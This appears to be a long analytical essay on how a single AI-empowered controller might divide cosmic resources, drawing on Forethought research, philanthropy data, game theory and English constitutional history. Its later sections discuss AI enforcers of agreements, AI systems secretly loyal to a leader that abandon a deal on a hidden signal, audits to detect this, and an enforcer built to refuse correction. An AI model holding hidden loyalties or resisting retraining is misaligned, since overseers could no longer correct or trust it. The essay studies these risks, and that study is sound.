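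Copies might not stay alike, though. Forethought compares the moral reflection people have done so far to a ten-metre walk, after which people who set out from the same spot are still close together. After 100 miles, even slight differences in direction would leave them far apart. If reflection is a random walk, two people who start a distance *a* apart and each wander a typical distance *r* end up about √(*a*² + 2*r*²) apart. When *r* is ten times *a*, this is 14.18*a* for two strangers and 14.14*a* for two copies, so their starting points hardly affect how far apart they end up. But this assumes each person's steps are independent. Copies who reasoned the same way and consulted the same AI advisers would take many of the same steps. Even if they did wander apart, that wouldn't necessarily bring any of them closer to the truth.

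Recipients who start out different may also become more alike. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People who depended on a controller's goodwill might change their values in a similar way.

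A controller could try to improve on the lottery by screening candidates for a commitment to doing good and a willingness to reflect, though it couldn't test for the correct values without knowing what they are. If screening made bodhisattvas and rivals both a hundred times as common, 100 recipients would achieve the 43 percent that otherwise takes 10,000. The recipients could still never average more than 50 percent, because equally committed rivals would pass the same tests. Excluding the rivals would remove that limit, but a controller that knew how to do so would already know the correct view and could pursue it directly.

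The controller's choice of recipients matters less if it keeps most of the resources. If the controller is itself a rival and keeps nine-tenths of the distant galaxies, the limit falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, no matter how many people share the rest.

### Whether AIs could take the place of recipients

A controller might instead keep everything and order its AIs to develop many value systems. Forethought calls powerholders who would do this "superreflectors". Their AIs would build the best case for every known human value system, invent millions of new ones, and search them all for insights that powerholders might accept. Forethought expects this to produce all the value that champions of rare views could add, and more. It guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people are superreflectors, so it expects gains from champions only up to about 10,000 powerholders. A sole controller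 who was a superreflector would not need anyone else to obtain the value that champions could add.

AIs may therefore be better than people at supplying moral ideas. But in the bodhisattva model, an idea has no value until someone spends resources on it. A bodhisattva with a galaxy can act on a view that everyone else finds absurd, while a view developed by the controller's AIs gets only the resources the controller chooses to spend on it. Many people would not act on conclusions they find alien, and Forethought compares persuading them with explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

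Suppose the AIs are certain to find the correct view, and a controller who accepted it would spend everything on it. With no rivals, that controller would achieve 100 percent of the possible value. To match the 43 percent expected from 10,000 random recipients, the controller would need at least a 43 percent chance of being persuaded. A chance that high seems optimistic for a random person, and more so for someone who wanted sole control.

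Persuasion may also take more than good arguments. Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, 2026) is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." An AI could explain in an afternoon what someone learns from forty years in a monastery, but the explanation wouldn't turn the controller into someone who had lived there that long.

The controller could give AIs their own shares to spend on their own values, which would make them real holders and remove the need to persuade the controller. In a July 2026 Forethought podcast, Goldstein and Salib favoured something similar in politics, giving the vote to AIs with their own values instead of handing everything over to a superintelligence.

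Giving shares to 10,000 AIs would work as well as giving them to 10,000 strangers only if the AIs' values differed as much. AIs that all came from one model trained to please the controller would be more like the controller's followers than like strangers. AIs with randomly invented values would vary more, but if the correct view is one that people would reach by reflecting, an invented value system is less likely than a human one to lead to it. AIs trained in many different human moral traditions might do better, but most of those traditions already have living adherents, and the controller could give the shares to them instead.

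## Reasons a controller might have to share

A controller that gives away galaxies, whether to 10,000 strangers or a few friends, gives up resources it could have used itself. It needs a reason to do this, and different reasons lead to very different divisions. Some support a tiny gift that would still satisfy most people on Earth. Another could lead a controller to spend nearly everything on a shared good without giving anyone else any galaxies.

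### Cheap generosity

The simplest argument is that sharing would cost a controller so little that it would need hardly any goodwill. The argument has two premises: many people have satiable values, and the controller cares at least slightly whether they get what they want. Suppose the controller's own values are linear, and count everything as a fraction of what it would get by keeping all its resources. If it puts a value of *w* on fully satisfying the satiable group, and doing so takes a fraction *s* of all resources, it should share when

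*w* > *s*.

If the group needs one galaxy in a thousand, the controller has to care about the group only a thousandth as much as about its own project to justify sharing. The reachable universe contains billions of galaxies, so the threshold could be below a billionth. Forethought concludes that people should aim to give easily satisfied views the small fraction they need, since this could secure a near-best future by the standards of many views at once.

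This reasoning supports only a small share, and it gives people with linear values much less reason to give anything away. If a hedonist controller values a galaxy of worship at half a galaxy of happiness, it gives the worshippers nothing, since it would lose value on every galaxy it handed over.

A controller with satiable values could be far more generous, and so could some vain ones. A controller that mainly wants to own more than anyone else could give 900 people a thousandth of all resources each, keep the remaining tenth, and still own a hundred times as much as any of them. This works only if it wants to be first rather than as far ahead as possible.

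The small amount at stake also makes this motive fragile. If a controller gains only a billionth of what it cares about by sharing, a mild dislike of the recipients or the bother of arranging the gift can deter it.

### What very rich people give

Billionaires are the closest comparison we have to a single controller, since most of them have far more money than they could spend on comfort. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income and 0.3 percent of their wealth.

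A more recent case looks much the same. According to John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*, the Amazon founder's gifts of shares that year came to under 0.3 percent of his stake in the company. Bezos has also promised $10 billion to his Earth Fund, which has spent about a quarter of it with four years to go.

A few people give far more. MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, gave $7 billion in 2025, about a third of the total from the largest American gifts that year (Lake 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*). George Soros has given away an estimated 76 percent of his fortune (Lake 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). A few big givers like these pull up the average, and a country with hundreds of billionaires gets something close to that average. A world with one controller gets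 a single draw, which is likely to fall below the average because the typical billionaire gives less.

Even the ordinary rate of giving would be enough for satiable values. A controller who gave away 0.3 percent of a thousand galaxies would give away three, when one might be enough. But philanthropists mostly fund causes they choose themselves. A controller who did the same might use billions of star systems for its own idea of charity and leave no one else anything to trade. GiveDirectly, a charity described by Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, comes closer to handing out shares of the resources, because it sends unconditional cash to poor households.

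Today's donors also have a tax incentive to give, which a controller would lack. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Gilded Giving 2026* that American taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar that an ultra-wealthy person donates. At that maximum, someone who gives away 6 percent of their income sacrifices only about 1.6 percent. But a controller would also have no competitors to outspend and no company to keep afloat, so it might find giving easier than a billionaire does. The evidence on billionaires is probably best read as a warning that great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous.

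### Pledges by the leaders of AI companies

The people running AI companies are more likely than most billionaires to become controllers, and some of them have promised much more than 6 percent. The seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion when it went public in November 2026. But Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company called these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

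Anthropic has separately put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns outright. According to the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly.

Elon Musk responded to that announcement by recommending that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. The next day he pledged one share of SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, to every child in America. Chapman (2026), in *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company*, valued the pledge at about $10.66 billion and noted that Musk had not explained how he would carry it out. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns to ordinary people. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive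 IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that the companies had not decided how such schemes would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

If Anthropic's founders keep their pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth, they will be among the most generous rich people alive. The historian Benjamin Soskis, whom Pollard interviewed, thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI wealth to move faster. The founders would still have about $4 billion each on average. The pledge therefore suggests that their personal wants can be satisfied, but it doesn't show that they would fund values they disagree with, since they could spend everything they give away on their own moral aims.

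Anthropic's founders can also give away the money without giving up their voting power. Through a special share, they jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that each founder keeps a say over the joint votes as long as they keep 2 percent of the shares they held when the company went public. They could give away the other 98 percent. A controller could similarly share its income while keeping every important decision for itself.

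### Doubt about its own values

A controller that suspects its values are wrong might also share as a hedge, giving resources to each moral view it has some confidence in. However, a controller that maximises expected value won't hedge between linear views, because every further unit of resources does the most expected good in the same place. It gives everything to one view, like Lloyd's donor, who was 60 percent confident in global health, and it would do the same at 51 percent confidence if the stakes were equal.

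Diminishing returns give an uncertain controller a reason to share. If value on each view rises with the square root of the resources it gets, the controller should divide resources in proportion to the square of its confidence in each view. A controller that is 90 percent confident in one view would give the other about 1.2 percent of the resources. If value rises with the logarithm of the resources instead, the other view would get 10 percent.

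The case for hedging is strongest when the second view is satiable. Suppose the controller favors a linear view but has 1 percent confidence in a view that a thousandth of all resources would fully satisfy. By giving the second view that thousandth, the controller loses about 0.001 of the best expected outcome and gains 0.01, ten times as much. This assumes that the best possible world on each view is equally good. If the linear view's best world were a billion times better, the controller would keep the thousandth for the linear view. The case for hedging would also be weaker if, as Forethought argues, a levelling-off view becomes nearly linear when the universe already contains a lot of good.

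The alternative is a different decision rule. Forethought describes a person as two equally weighted sub-agents, one selfish and one concerned with goods that everyone values, who strike a Nash bargain over what the person does. If both value resources linearly and one gets a fraction *x* of the total, the bargain maximises *x*(1 − *x*), so each gets half. If only the selfish one has logarithmic returns, the other's share grows with wealth. If the selfish sub-agent's utility is the logarithm of one plus its resources, the other would get about 84 percent of a thousand units and 95 percent of a billion.

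A controller who bargained with itself like this could support giving others a very large share. But the rule gives a confident controller no reason to doubt itself, and Forethought observes that people generally don't act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality. They want more of the things they like, including their own power.

Doubt can also be a reason to wait. A controller that expects its AI advisers to make moral progress could keep everything in reserve until they do, since it can still give galaxies away later but may not be able to get them back. Waiting makes less sense if the controller thinks power might worsen its judgement.

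### Agreements made before anyone has won

Before anyone has control, even selfish people can have a reason to agree to share. Suppose two AI projects each have a 50 percent chance of winning everything, and could agree to split it evenly whoever wins. A project with linear values is indifferent, because it scores 0.5 on average either way. A risk-averse project prefers the guaranteed half. If its score is the square root of its share, for example, half of everything scores about 0.71, while the gamble scores 0.5 on average.

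Now suppose the contest would itself destroy some of the prize, through war, sabotage or a rushed AI system that nobody can control. A linear project with probability *p* of winning a contest that destroys a fraction *c* of everything should accept any guaranteed share of at least

*p*(1 − *c*).

The smallest guaranteed share that different projects should accept instead of an even chance of total control is:

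| The project's values | Contest costs nothing | Contest destroys 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 45% |
| Square-root returns | 25% | 22.5% |
| Satisfied by a thousandth of everything | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The project in the last row would be half satisfied with 0.05% of the prize, which is as good on average as the gamble. An even split would double its score. Two linear projects have less to gain from splitting, but if the contest destroys a tenth of the prize, both do at least as well with any split between 45–55 and 55–45.

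Overconfidence can prevent a deal. If two linear projects each think they have a 60 percent chance of winning, no split will satisfy both unless a contest would destroy at least a sixth of the prize. A lead can also prevent a deal. A linear project that is 99 percent sure of winning a contest that would destroy 1 percent of the prize will insist on about 98 percent. If it were certain to win and the contest would destroy nothing, it would have no reason to sign.

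People who would settle for little now may hold out for far more once they are very rich, so an agreement is easier to reach early. However, people who sell their claim to distant galaxies today may regret it.

This motive can support very large shares, up to half for an equal rival, but only for parties who might win or could make the contest damaging for the others. A farmer in Malawi has no chance of building superintelligence, so two projects could agree to divide the universe between themselves and leave the farmer nothing, unless one of them cared about people like that farmer or feared what those people's governments might do. Even a party to the agreement would need a way to make the winner honour it.

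### The common good principle and the windfall clause

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He hoped that people would commit to this early, while it was still unclear who might win. A company could do so by adopting a windfall clause, a promise to share any annual profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars. The promise would cost the company almost nothing when it was made, because the company would almost certainly never reach the threshold.

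O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which proposes that a company owe a larger fraction of its profits as they grow relative to world output. The reasoning is the same as for a project with a small chance of winning. A company that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a windfall and pledges half of it gives up, on average, only a two-thousandth of the windfall. In return it gets public goodwill right away, and perhaps employees who prefer to work for a company that has made such a promise.

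AI companies have been more willing to say they serve the common good than to commit to it by contract. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all. In 2019 the company went further and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to its nonprofit, which would have received nearly all of an extreme windfall. A restructuring in 2025 replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the company, plus a right to more if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

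Anthropic's fund is somewhat similar, in that its share of the company could rise with the company's value. The board may add another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent increase in value above a baseline, which Canelakes reports is the company's price when it went public. If the increases compound and the board approves every step, the fund would own 25 percent of the company after ten steps, when the company would be worth about $86 trillion. But the board can decline any step. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by Pollard and Grantham-Philips, regards the announcement as a statement of what the company intends to do later.

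In June 2026, Anthropic also published proposals for how governments might share revenue if AI causes an "unprecedented" level of economic disruption. According to Fortune (2026), the options include a basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity. These options depend on governments still being able to tax AI companies.

Promises to share profits are also weak when applied to a controller, because profits come from selling things. A controller whose AIs can mine, build and defend whatever it wants doesn't need to sell anything, so it could own most of the solar system and report no profit. A clause meant for that situation would have to cover the resources themselves.

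### Cooperation with agents it will never meet

A controller with no trading partners on Earth might still have a reason to cooperate with agents elsewhere. The universe may be large enough to contain vast numbers of other civilisations that are too distant ever to affect us, including some whose rulers reason much as the controller would. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* is the idea that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Caspar Oesterheld set it out in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality".

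The idea relies on *evidential decision theory*, under which people should choose the action they would be most pleased to learn they had taken. Suppose someone plays a game against an exact copy of themselves in another room. Each can keep $1 or have $10 sent to the other. Under *causal decision theory*, which counts only an action's effects, they should keep the dollar, since their choice can't change what the copy does. Under evidential decision theory, they should send the $10, because they could then infer that the copy had almost certainly sent it too.

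Forethought applies this reasoning to self-sims and consensium. A controller who spends a unit of resources on self-sims learns that similar agents elsewhere are probably doing the same, but it doesn't care about their self-sims unless they are copies of itself. If it spends the unit on consensium, it learns that all those agents are probably funding something it values. With *m* again standing for how much it values consensium compared with self-sims, switching is worthwhile if

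*m* × (correlated agents who would fund consensium) / (correlated agents who share its taste in self-sims) ≥ 1.

This is the rule for moral public goods on Earth, with distant agents in place of fellow citizens. A controller also can't expect to free-ride on the others' funding of consensium, because refusing to contribute would be evidence that they were refusing too. Forethought thinks the ratio could exceed 10³⁰, which would lead even a very selfish dictator to spend nearly everything on consensium.

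The case for sharing depends heavily on how closely these agents' decisions are linked. Suppose there are a million other agents for each copy whose self-sims the controller values, and that the controller's choice shifts each one's probability of funding consensium by one percentage point. Together, the million agents count as much as 10,000 perfectly correlated ones. If *m* is 0.001, consensium is ten times as good as self-sims. If there are only 10,000 other agents per copy, it is a tenth as good, and the controller stays selfish. The Forethought researchers disagree about this ratio, because agents who reason alike may also tend to want the same things.

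The controller also has to accept evidential decision theory or something close to it, and many philosophers don't. It has to believe that the distant agents exist, and it has to care about what happens in places it will never reach. It has to guess what those agents value. Forethought suggests that civilisations capable of this kind of cooperation might mostly value useful things such as survival, growth and knowledge, which may not be what is best.

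Even if all this holds, the controller could fund consensium itself and keep every galaxy, capturing the gains from a moral public good without any pluralism. Justifying a division among value systems therefore requires a different argument. Suppose there are 1,000 distant worlds, each with its own controller, and ten value systems, each held by 100 of the controllers. If every controller keeps its whole world, each value system gets 100 worlds. If every controller divides its world equally among the ten value systems, each still gets the equivalent of 100 worlds, so none of them gains if their values are linear.

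If returns diminish within each world, as they did for the temples of the two religions, the gain from sharing can be large. With ten value systems and square-root returns, each value system scores 100 when the controllers keep everything and about 316 when they share equally. Evidential cooperation could therefore give a controller a reason to divide its resources equally among all ten, including the nine it doesn't hold, if it wants some of what it values in every world. This form of the argument gives a controller with linear values no additional reason to share unless the controller can find a hybrid or a shared good.

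### Reputation and fear of resistance

Public opinion already gives AI leaders a reason to promise to share. Rao (2026), in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, linked the pledge to technology firms' attempts to win over an increasingly sceptical public. In a poll Chapman cites, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. People with such worries can vote for taxes, refuse permission for data centres or buy from someone else. Collins and colleagues argue more generally that philanthropy has become one way very rich Americans defend their wealth and status.

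A controller wouldn't need voters' permission or customers' money, but it might still want to be admired. Praise from people who have no choice but to give it may not mean much to the controller. If it wanted sincere respect from independent people, it would have a reason to make some people independent. However, a controller that wants only to feel loved doesn't have to share, because it can surround itself with flattering AIs or use persuasive ones to make people grateful for very little.

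Fear also becomes a weaker reason to share as a controller's power grows. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an uprising will take everything, and that generous concessions would remove the danger. A ruler with linear values should be willing to give up as much as 10 percent of what it has. A project that is ahead but not yet unbeatable has a strong reason to offer rivals and the public a share, since they could still attack its data centres or cut off its chips. As its control becomes complete, the chance of a successful uprising falls towards zero, and so does the share it is willing to give up to prevent one. It may still have to reward its own insiders for their loyalty, but that is different from sharing with everyone else.

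In a universe of billions of galaxies, even a very small fear of being overthrown could give a controller reason to share a lot. A controller with a billion galaxies and a one-in-a-million chance of being overthrown could justify giving away up to a thousand of them to remove that risk, which would be plenty for everyone with satiable values. But this reason applies only if sharing takes fewer resources than other ways of reducing the danger. If AI surveillance reduces it just as much using only a few star systems, a frightened controller will choose surveillance. The controller may also worry that people with galaxies of their own would be more dangerous than people without them.

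### Which motives survive victory

Sorting the motives by whether they outlast the contest for power gives:

| Motive | Once control is complete | Who gets resources |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Survives if the controller has any | People with satiable values, as much as they need |
| Moral doubt | Survives if the controller has doubts and hedges | Views the controller takes seriously |
| Evidential cooperation | Survives if the controller accepts the reasoning | Mostly shared goods, sometimes other value systems |
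| Desire for esteem | Survives in part | People whose respect the controller wants |
| Agreement before victory | The reason to sign is gone, but the promise remains | Parties that could have won or done damage |
| Need for public approval | Disappears | Voters and customers |
| Fear of resistance | Shrinks towards nothing | People able to resist |

The last three motives can move almost anyone, even someone entirely selfish. The first four depend on what the controller is like, so their effect after victory depends on who wins. A controller with a little goodwill would probably satisfy the homesteaders. The worshippers want as many galaxies as they can get, and would need a controller that took their religion seriously or had once needed their agreement. If they had been the controller's equal rival, an agreement could promise them half of everything even if the controller thought worship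 was worthless, but such a controller would gain the most by breaking it.

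## Whether a controller can bind itself to a division

A promise that is worth making now can be worth breaking later, which economists call a commitment problem. Most people get around it by signing contracts, because a court can make them pay if they back out. No court has authority over a controller, so something else must hold it to a promise to share the galaxies.

### The promise as a two-step game

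Take again the two evenly matched AI projects with linear values, whose fight would destroy a tenth of everything. One of them, the leader, offers the other half of all resources if it stands down. The rival moves first and either fights or stands down. If it stands down, the leader gains control of everything and then decides whether to hand over the half. Their scores, as percentages of everything, are:

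| What happens | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| They fight (average result) | 45 | 45 |
| The rival stands down and the leader pays | 50 | 50 |
| The rival stands down and the leader doesn't pay | 100 | 0 |

We can solve such a game by starting at the end. Once the rival has stood down, the leader scores 100 by breaking its promise and 50 by keeping it, so it breaks the promise. The rival can predict this, so it expects 0 from standing down and 45 from fighting, and it fights. Both average 45 when both could have had 50, so the leader loses as much as the rival does when the rival can't trust the leader's promise.

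A large enough penalty for breaking the promise would help. If the leader loses *f* points by breaking it, the leader will honour a promised share of at most *f* points. The rival won't stand down for less than 45 points, so the penalty must be at least 45. A rival who wants only a thousandth of everything is much easier to reassure, because a penalty of a tenth of a point would be enough, and a leader with a little goodwill might keep the promise without any penalty. The commitment problem therefore mostly affects people with linear values, who need large shares.

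### Why a good reputation isn't enough

Rulers who borrow money have always faced this problem. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how a ruler can make promises believable, either by building a record of keeping them or by accepting constraints that prevent the ruler from breaking them.

A king who defaults keeps the lenders' money but may find that nobody lends to him again. Suppose he gains *D* by defaulting, good credit is worth *b* to him in every later year, and he values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's. He should repay if

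*b*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *D*.

If *D* is 100 and *b* is 10, the ruler repays only if δ is at least 0.91. In a war that could cost him his throne, he cares much less about next year. If δ falls to 0.8, his future credit is worth only 40 and he defaults. North and Weingast think this is why reputation seldom restrained rulers for long, since expensive wars kept pushing them to break their word.

Reputation also fails when the ruler finds someone else to borrow from. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. A controller can do without everybody, because its AIs can supply whatever it might want from other people. Its *b* is therefore close to zero, and reputation doesn't restrain it however patient it is.

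### England after 1688

North and Weingast's main case is the English Crown. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the interest at the end of the year but refused to return the principal. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid the loan in 1628.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, William and Mary replaced James II, and Parliament gained much more say over government finances. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. The government's loans went through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop payment if the government stopped paying interest, so a default would have cut off the government's credit. A king who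 ignored these limits also risked being deposed, as James had been.

The English government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from under 3 percent of national output to about 40 percent. The government paid 14 percent interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s and 3 percent by the 1730s. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to trust the government, since they were lending far more at lower rates.

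Later research has weakened the evidence from interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, and Britain paid no less than European countries that protected property less well. The jump in borrowing is harder to dismiss, although a war with France gave the government an unusually strong reason to borrow.

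Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but deny that it worked by making the Crown's promises credible. They found very few new rules in the settlement. A statute from the reign of Edward III, more than three centuries earlier, had already called for a parliament every year. After 1689 Parliament did meet every year, though no new law required it. They argue that the balance of power had shifted and Parliament could now enforce existing laws.

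Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, does find an important new rule, which is that Parliament began to put short time limits on the king's income. James II received most of his revenue for life. William III received the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five. Cox measures Parliament's hold over a monarch as

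*T*(1 + *r*)^(−*n*)/(*P* + *T*),

where *T* is the annual revenue that Parliament could end in *n* years, *P* is the monarch's permanent revenue and *r* is the rate at which the monarch discounts the future. The result is 7 percent for James II and 69 percent for William and Mary. Parliament became much more willing to grant taxes once it could stop them, and by 1700 tax receipts were three times their average between 1665 and 1685.

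These historians disagree about how much the written rules mattered, but in each account the king behaved better because other people controlled something he needed. A controller whose AIs do all the mining, building and fighting has a *T* of zero. It could adopt every rule in the English settlement and still break its promises to recipients, as James I broke his promises to lenders.

### Why an autocrat might want a court

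Roger Myerson, one of the two economists who proved the limit on Erika and Peter's trades, studied the problem from the ruler's side in 2008. In his model, a would-be ruler recruits supporters by promising to reward them after victory. Once he has won, he gains by cheating any one of them, and one cheated supporter is too weak to punish him. Supporters who foresee this won't risk much for him, so it is in his own interest to give them the power to bring him down. He can recruit more of them if he sets up a court or council where they can all see how he treats each one, and where they expect each other to turn on him if he cheats anybody.

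For example, suppose a ruler of 100 provinces has promised five each to ten captains, which leaves him 50. If he cheats one captain, he has 55. If there is a chance *p* that the others then overthrow him and he loses everything, he should keep his word when 55(1 − *p*) is less than 50, so a 10 percent chance is enough to deter him. But if he cheats all ten captains at once, he has 100, and only a chance of at least 50 percent will deter him. A moderate risk of overthrow can therefore stop a ruler from cheating his captains one at a time but not from cheating them all at once.

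Democracy may work in a similar way. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the rich promise to share their wealth while the poor can revolt. The poor don't believe the promise, because they expect the rich to withdraw it once the danger passes. The rich can make it believable by giving the poor the vote. Voters then set the tax rate, and the rich would need a coup or very broad agreement to take that power back.

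A controller could also set up a council or hold elections. But Myerson's ruler depends on captains who can desert him, while a controller's AI soldiers might never desert it.

### An AI that enforces the division

Advanced AI removes the controller's need for other people's help, but it might also provide a new way to keep promises. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI could preserve an institution's goals for an extremely long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) retells the argument for a world power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

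1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives this AI the power to enforce it. The AI might run the country itself. Or all military and police AIs might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building AIs that don't, and turn to the constitutional AI when something is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
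4. It reloads the original now and then to check that the working versions, which keep learning, still have the same goals.

Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and later generations read the rules differently. Forethought compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means.

In the two-project game, an enforcer like this would take away the leader's final choice. The rival could then stand down, sure of getting its half, and both would do better than if they fought. This would be one of the "iron-clad contracts" that Forethought hopes superintelligence will make possible. Two countries could also agree to make all their military and police AIs obey a treaty. Each would have to verify the other's AIs, which would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings.

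The leader has a strong reason to build the enforcer before the rival stands down, but hardly any reason afterwards, when the rival has nothing left to offer. A controller that has already won would build one only to restrain its later self, perhaps because it feared that power would corrupt it.

The same technology would make threats more believable. If Alice can bind herself irrevocably to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, he can no longer hope that she will relent. Somebody would have to decide which commitments an enforcer should uphold and which it should refuse.

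### Who can change the enforcer

By default, the controller could change an AI built to enforce the division, if its board keeps the final say over the AI's constitution, as Forethought expects. Such an enforcer binds nobody, since the controller could retrain it the day after the rival disarmed. Storing copies in several places doesn't help if the controller owns all the places, and neither does reloading the original if the controller can replace it.

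The controller could instead make every change depend on other people's consent. Suppose that five recipients each hold a key, retraining the enforcer requires all five keys, and each recipient has a 30 percent chance of giving in to bribes or pressure. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five give in is about 0.2 percent. If whatever sways one sways them all, the chance is 30 percent. It would probably be closer to 30 percent if the controller had very persuasive AIs or the power to hurt all five.

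A more drastic solution is an enforcer that refuses all changes. The controller couldn't retrain it, but nobody could repair it if its training had gone wrong. Many AI safety researchers work on *corrigibility*, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the right goals. An enforcer that resists its maker can't be fully corrigible. Requiring the recipients' consent for changes is a compromise, since it still allows repairs that everyone can see are necessary.

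### Who reads the unclear clauses

A controller that can interpret the constitution may not need to change it to revoke a group's share. Suppose the worshippers receive ten galaxies under a constitution that lets the controller take "necessary security measures". By default, the controller would decide which of its own measures were necessary. It could station warships in every star system, forbid travel and close the temples for inspection while the worshippers still held all ten galaxies. This would still be *revocation*, which covers making a share worthless to its holders as well as taking it back.

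The one real advantage of an AI judge over a human judge is that the parties can question it at length before they sign. They could describe a million imaginary disputes, see how it would decide each one, and rewrite any clause that gave a surprising result. A stored copy would then decide the same cases in the same way centuries later. This would settle much of what "necessary" means, but it wouldn't settle disputes that nobody had imagined. It also assumes that the AI answers honestly before the signing.

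### Checking for hidden loyalties

The AI might not answer honestly if its maker had secretly trained it to serve someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in a 2025 article on AI-enabled coups, which Forethought summarises, that AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, and that some of these loyalties could be impossible to detect. An enforcer with such a loyalty might uphold the division for years, then abandon it when the controller gave a secret signal.

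The rival in the two-project game doesn't need to be certain that the enforcer is honest. It gets 50 from an honest enforcer, nothing from one with a hidden loyalty and 45 from a fight, so it should stand down if the chance of a hidden loyalty is at most 10 percent. Suppose it initially puts that chance at one in three, and the enforcer then passes an audit that never raises false alarms. If the audit would have caught a hidden loyalty 80 percent of the time, the chance falls to 9 percent and the rival can stand down. If the audit would have caught it only half the time, the chance is still 20 percent and the rival should fight.

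An imperfect audit might be enough if fighting would be destructive, but the rival must be able to trust the audit. If the rival relies on the leader's AIs to inspect the leader's enforcer, the inspectors and the enforcer could share a hidden loyalty. The rival must also confirm that the AI it inspected is the one the leader will put in charge. A group that never had its own AI, such as the homesteaders, would have to take someone else's word for all of this.

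Forethought lists precautions such as thorough testing, security that limits even senior executives' access to the models, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. These could make it harder for anyone to become a controller, but they do much less to restrain someone who already is one, because a controller could own all the suppliers and employ all the testers.

Another proposal is to require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. This would be valuable against a president or chief executive who ordered an AI to do something illegal. It wouldn't bind a controller who can change the law, because the controller could pass a statute cancelling the worshippers' share, and a law-abiding AI would then help collect the galaxies. To bind the controller, the AI would have to follow a law that the controller couldn't amend, and keep following it when the controller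 tried to retrain it.

### Binding promises and early mistakes

A perfect enforcer would also preserve every mistake in the original division. Suppose a controller gives all the galaxies to living humans, and people learn a century later that digital minds can suffer. If the constitution gives owners complete freedom over the minds they create, the enforcer will protect the owners. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because it makes mistakes easier to undo. Voters don't need to know which policy is best as long as they can tell when things are going badly and vote out the people in charge.

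Goldstein and Salib also doubt that permanent lock-in is likely. The 2022 argument assumes a "dominant institution" whose military and economic power nobody can contest, and they point out that no such institution has ever existed. They don't see why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create one. They also question why people bargaining over their values would want such strong, long-lasting AI-backed deals, when contracts, elections and legislation already offer commitments of varying strength and length.

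The first doubt suggests that a controller may never arise, but it doesn't help anyone if one does. The two-project game suggests an answer to the second doubt. A rival that is about to disarm needs an extreme guarantee, because the winner will control the courts and an ordinary contract will be worthless. Groups that keep some power have less need for such a guarantee, and Goldstein and Salib's question is a good one for them.

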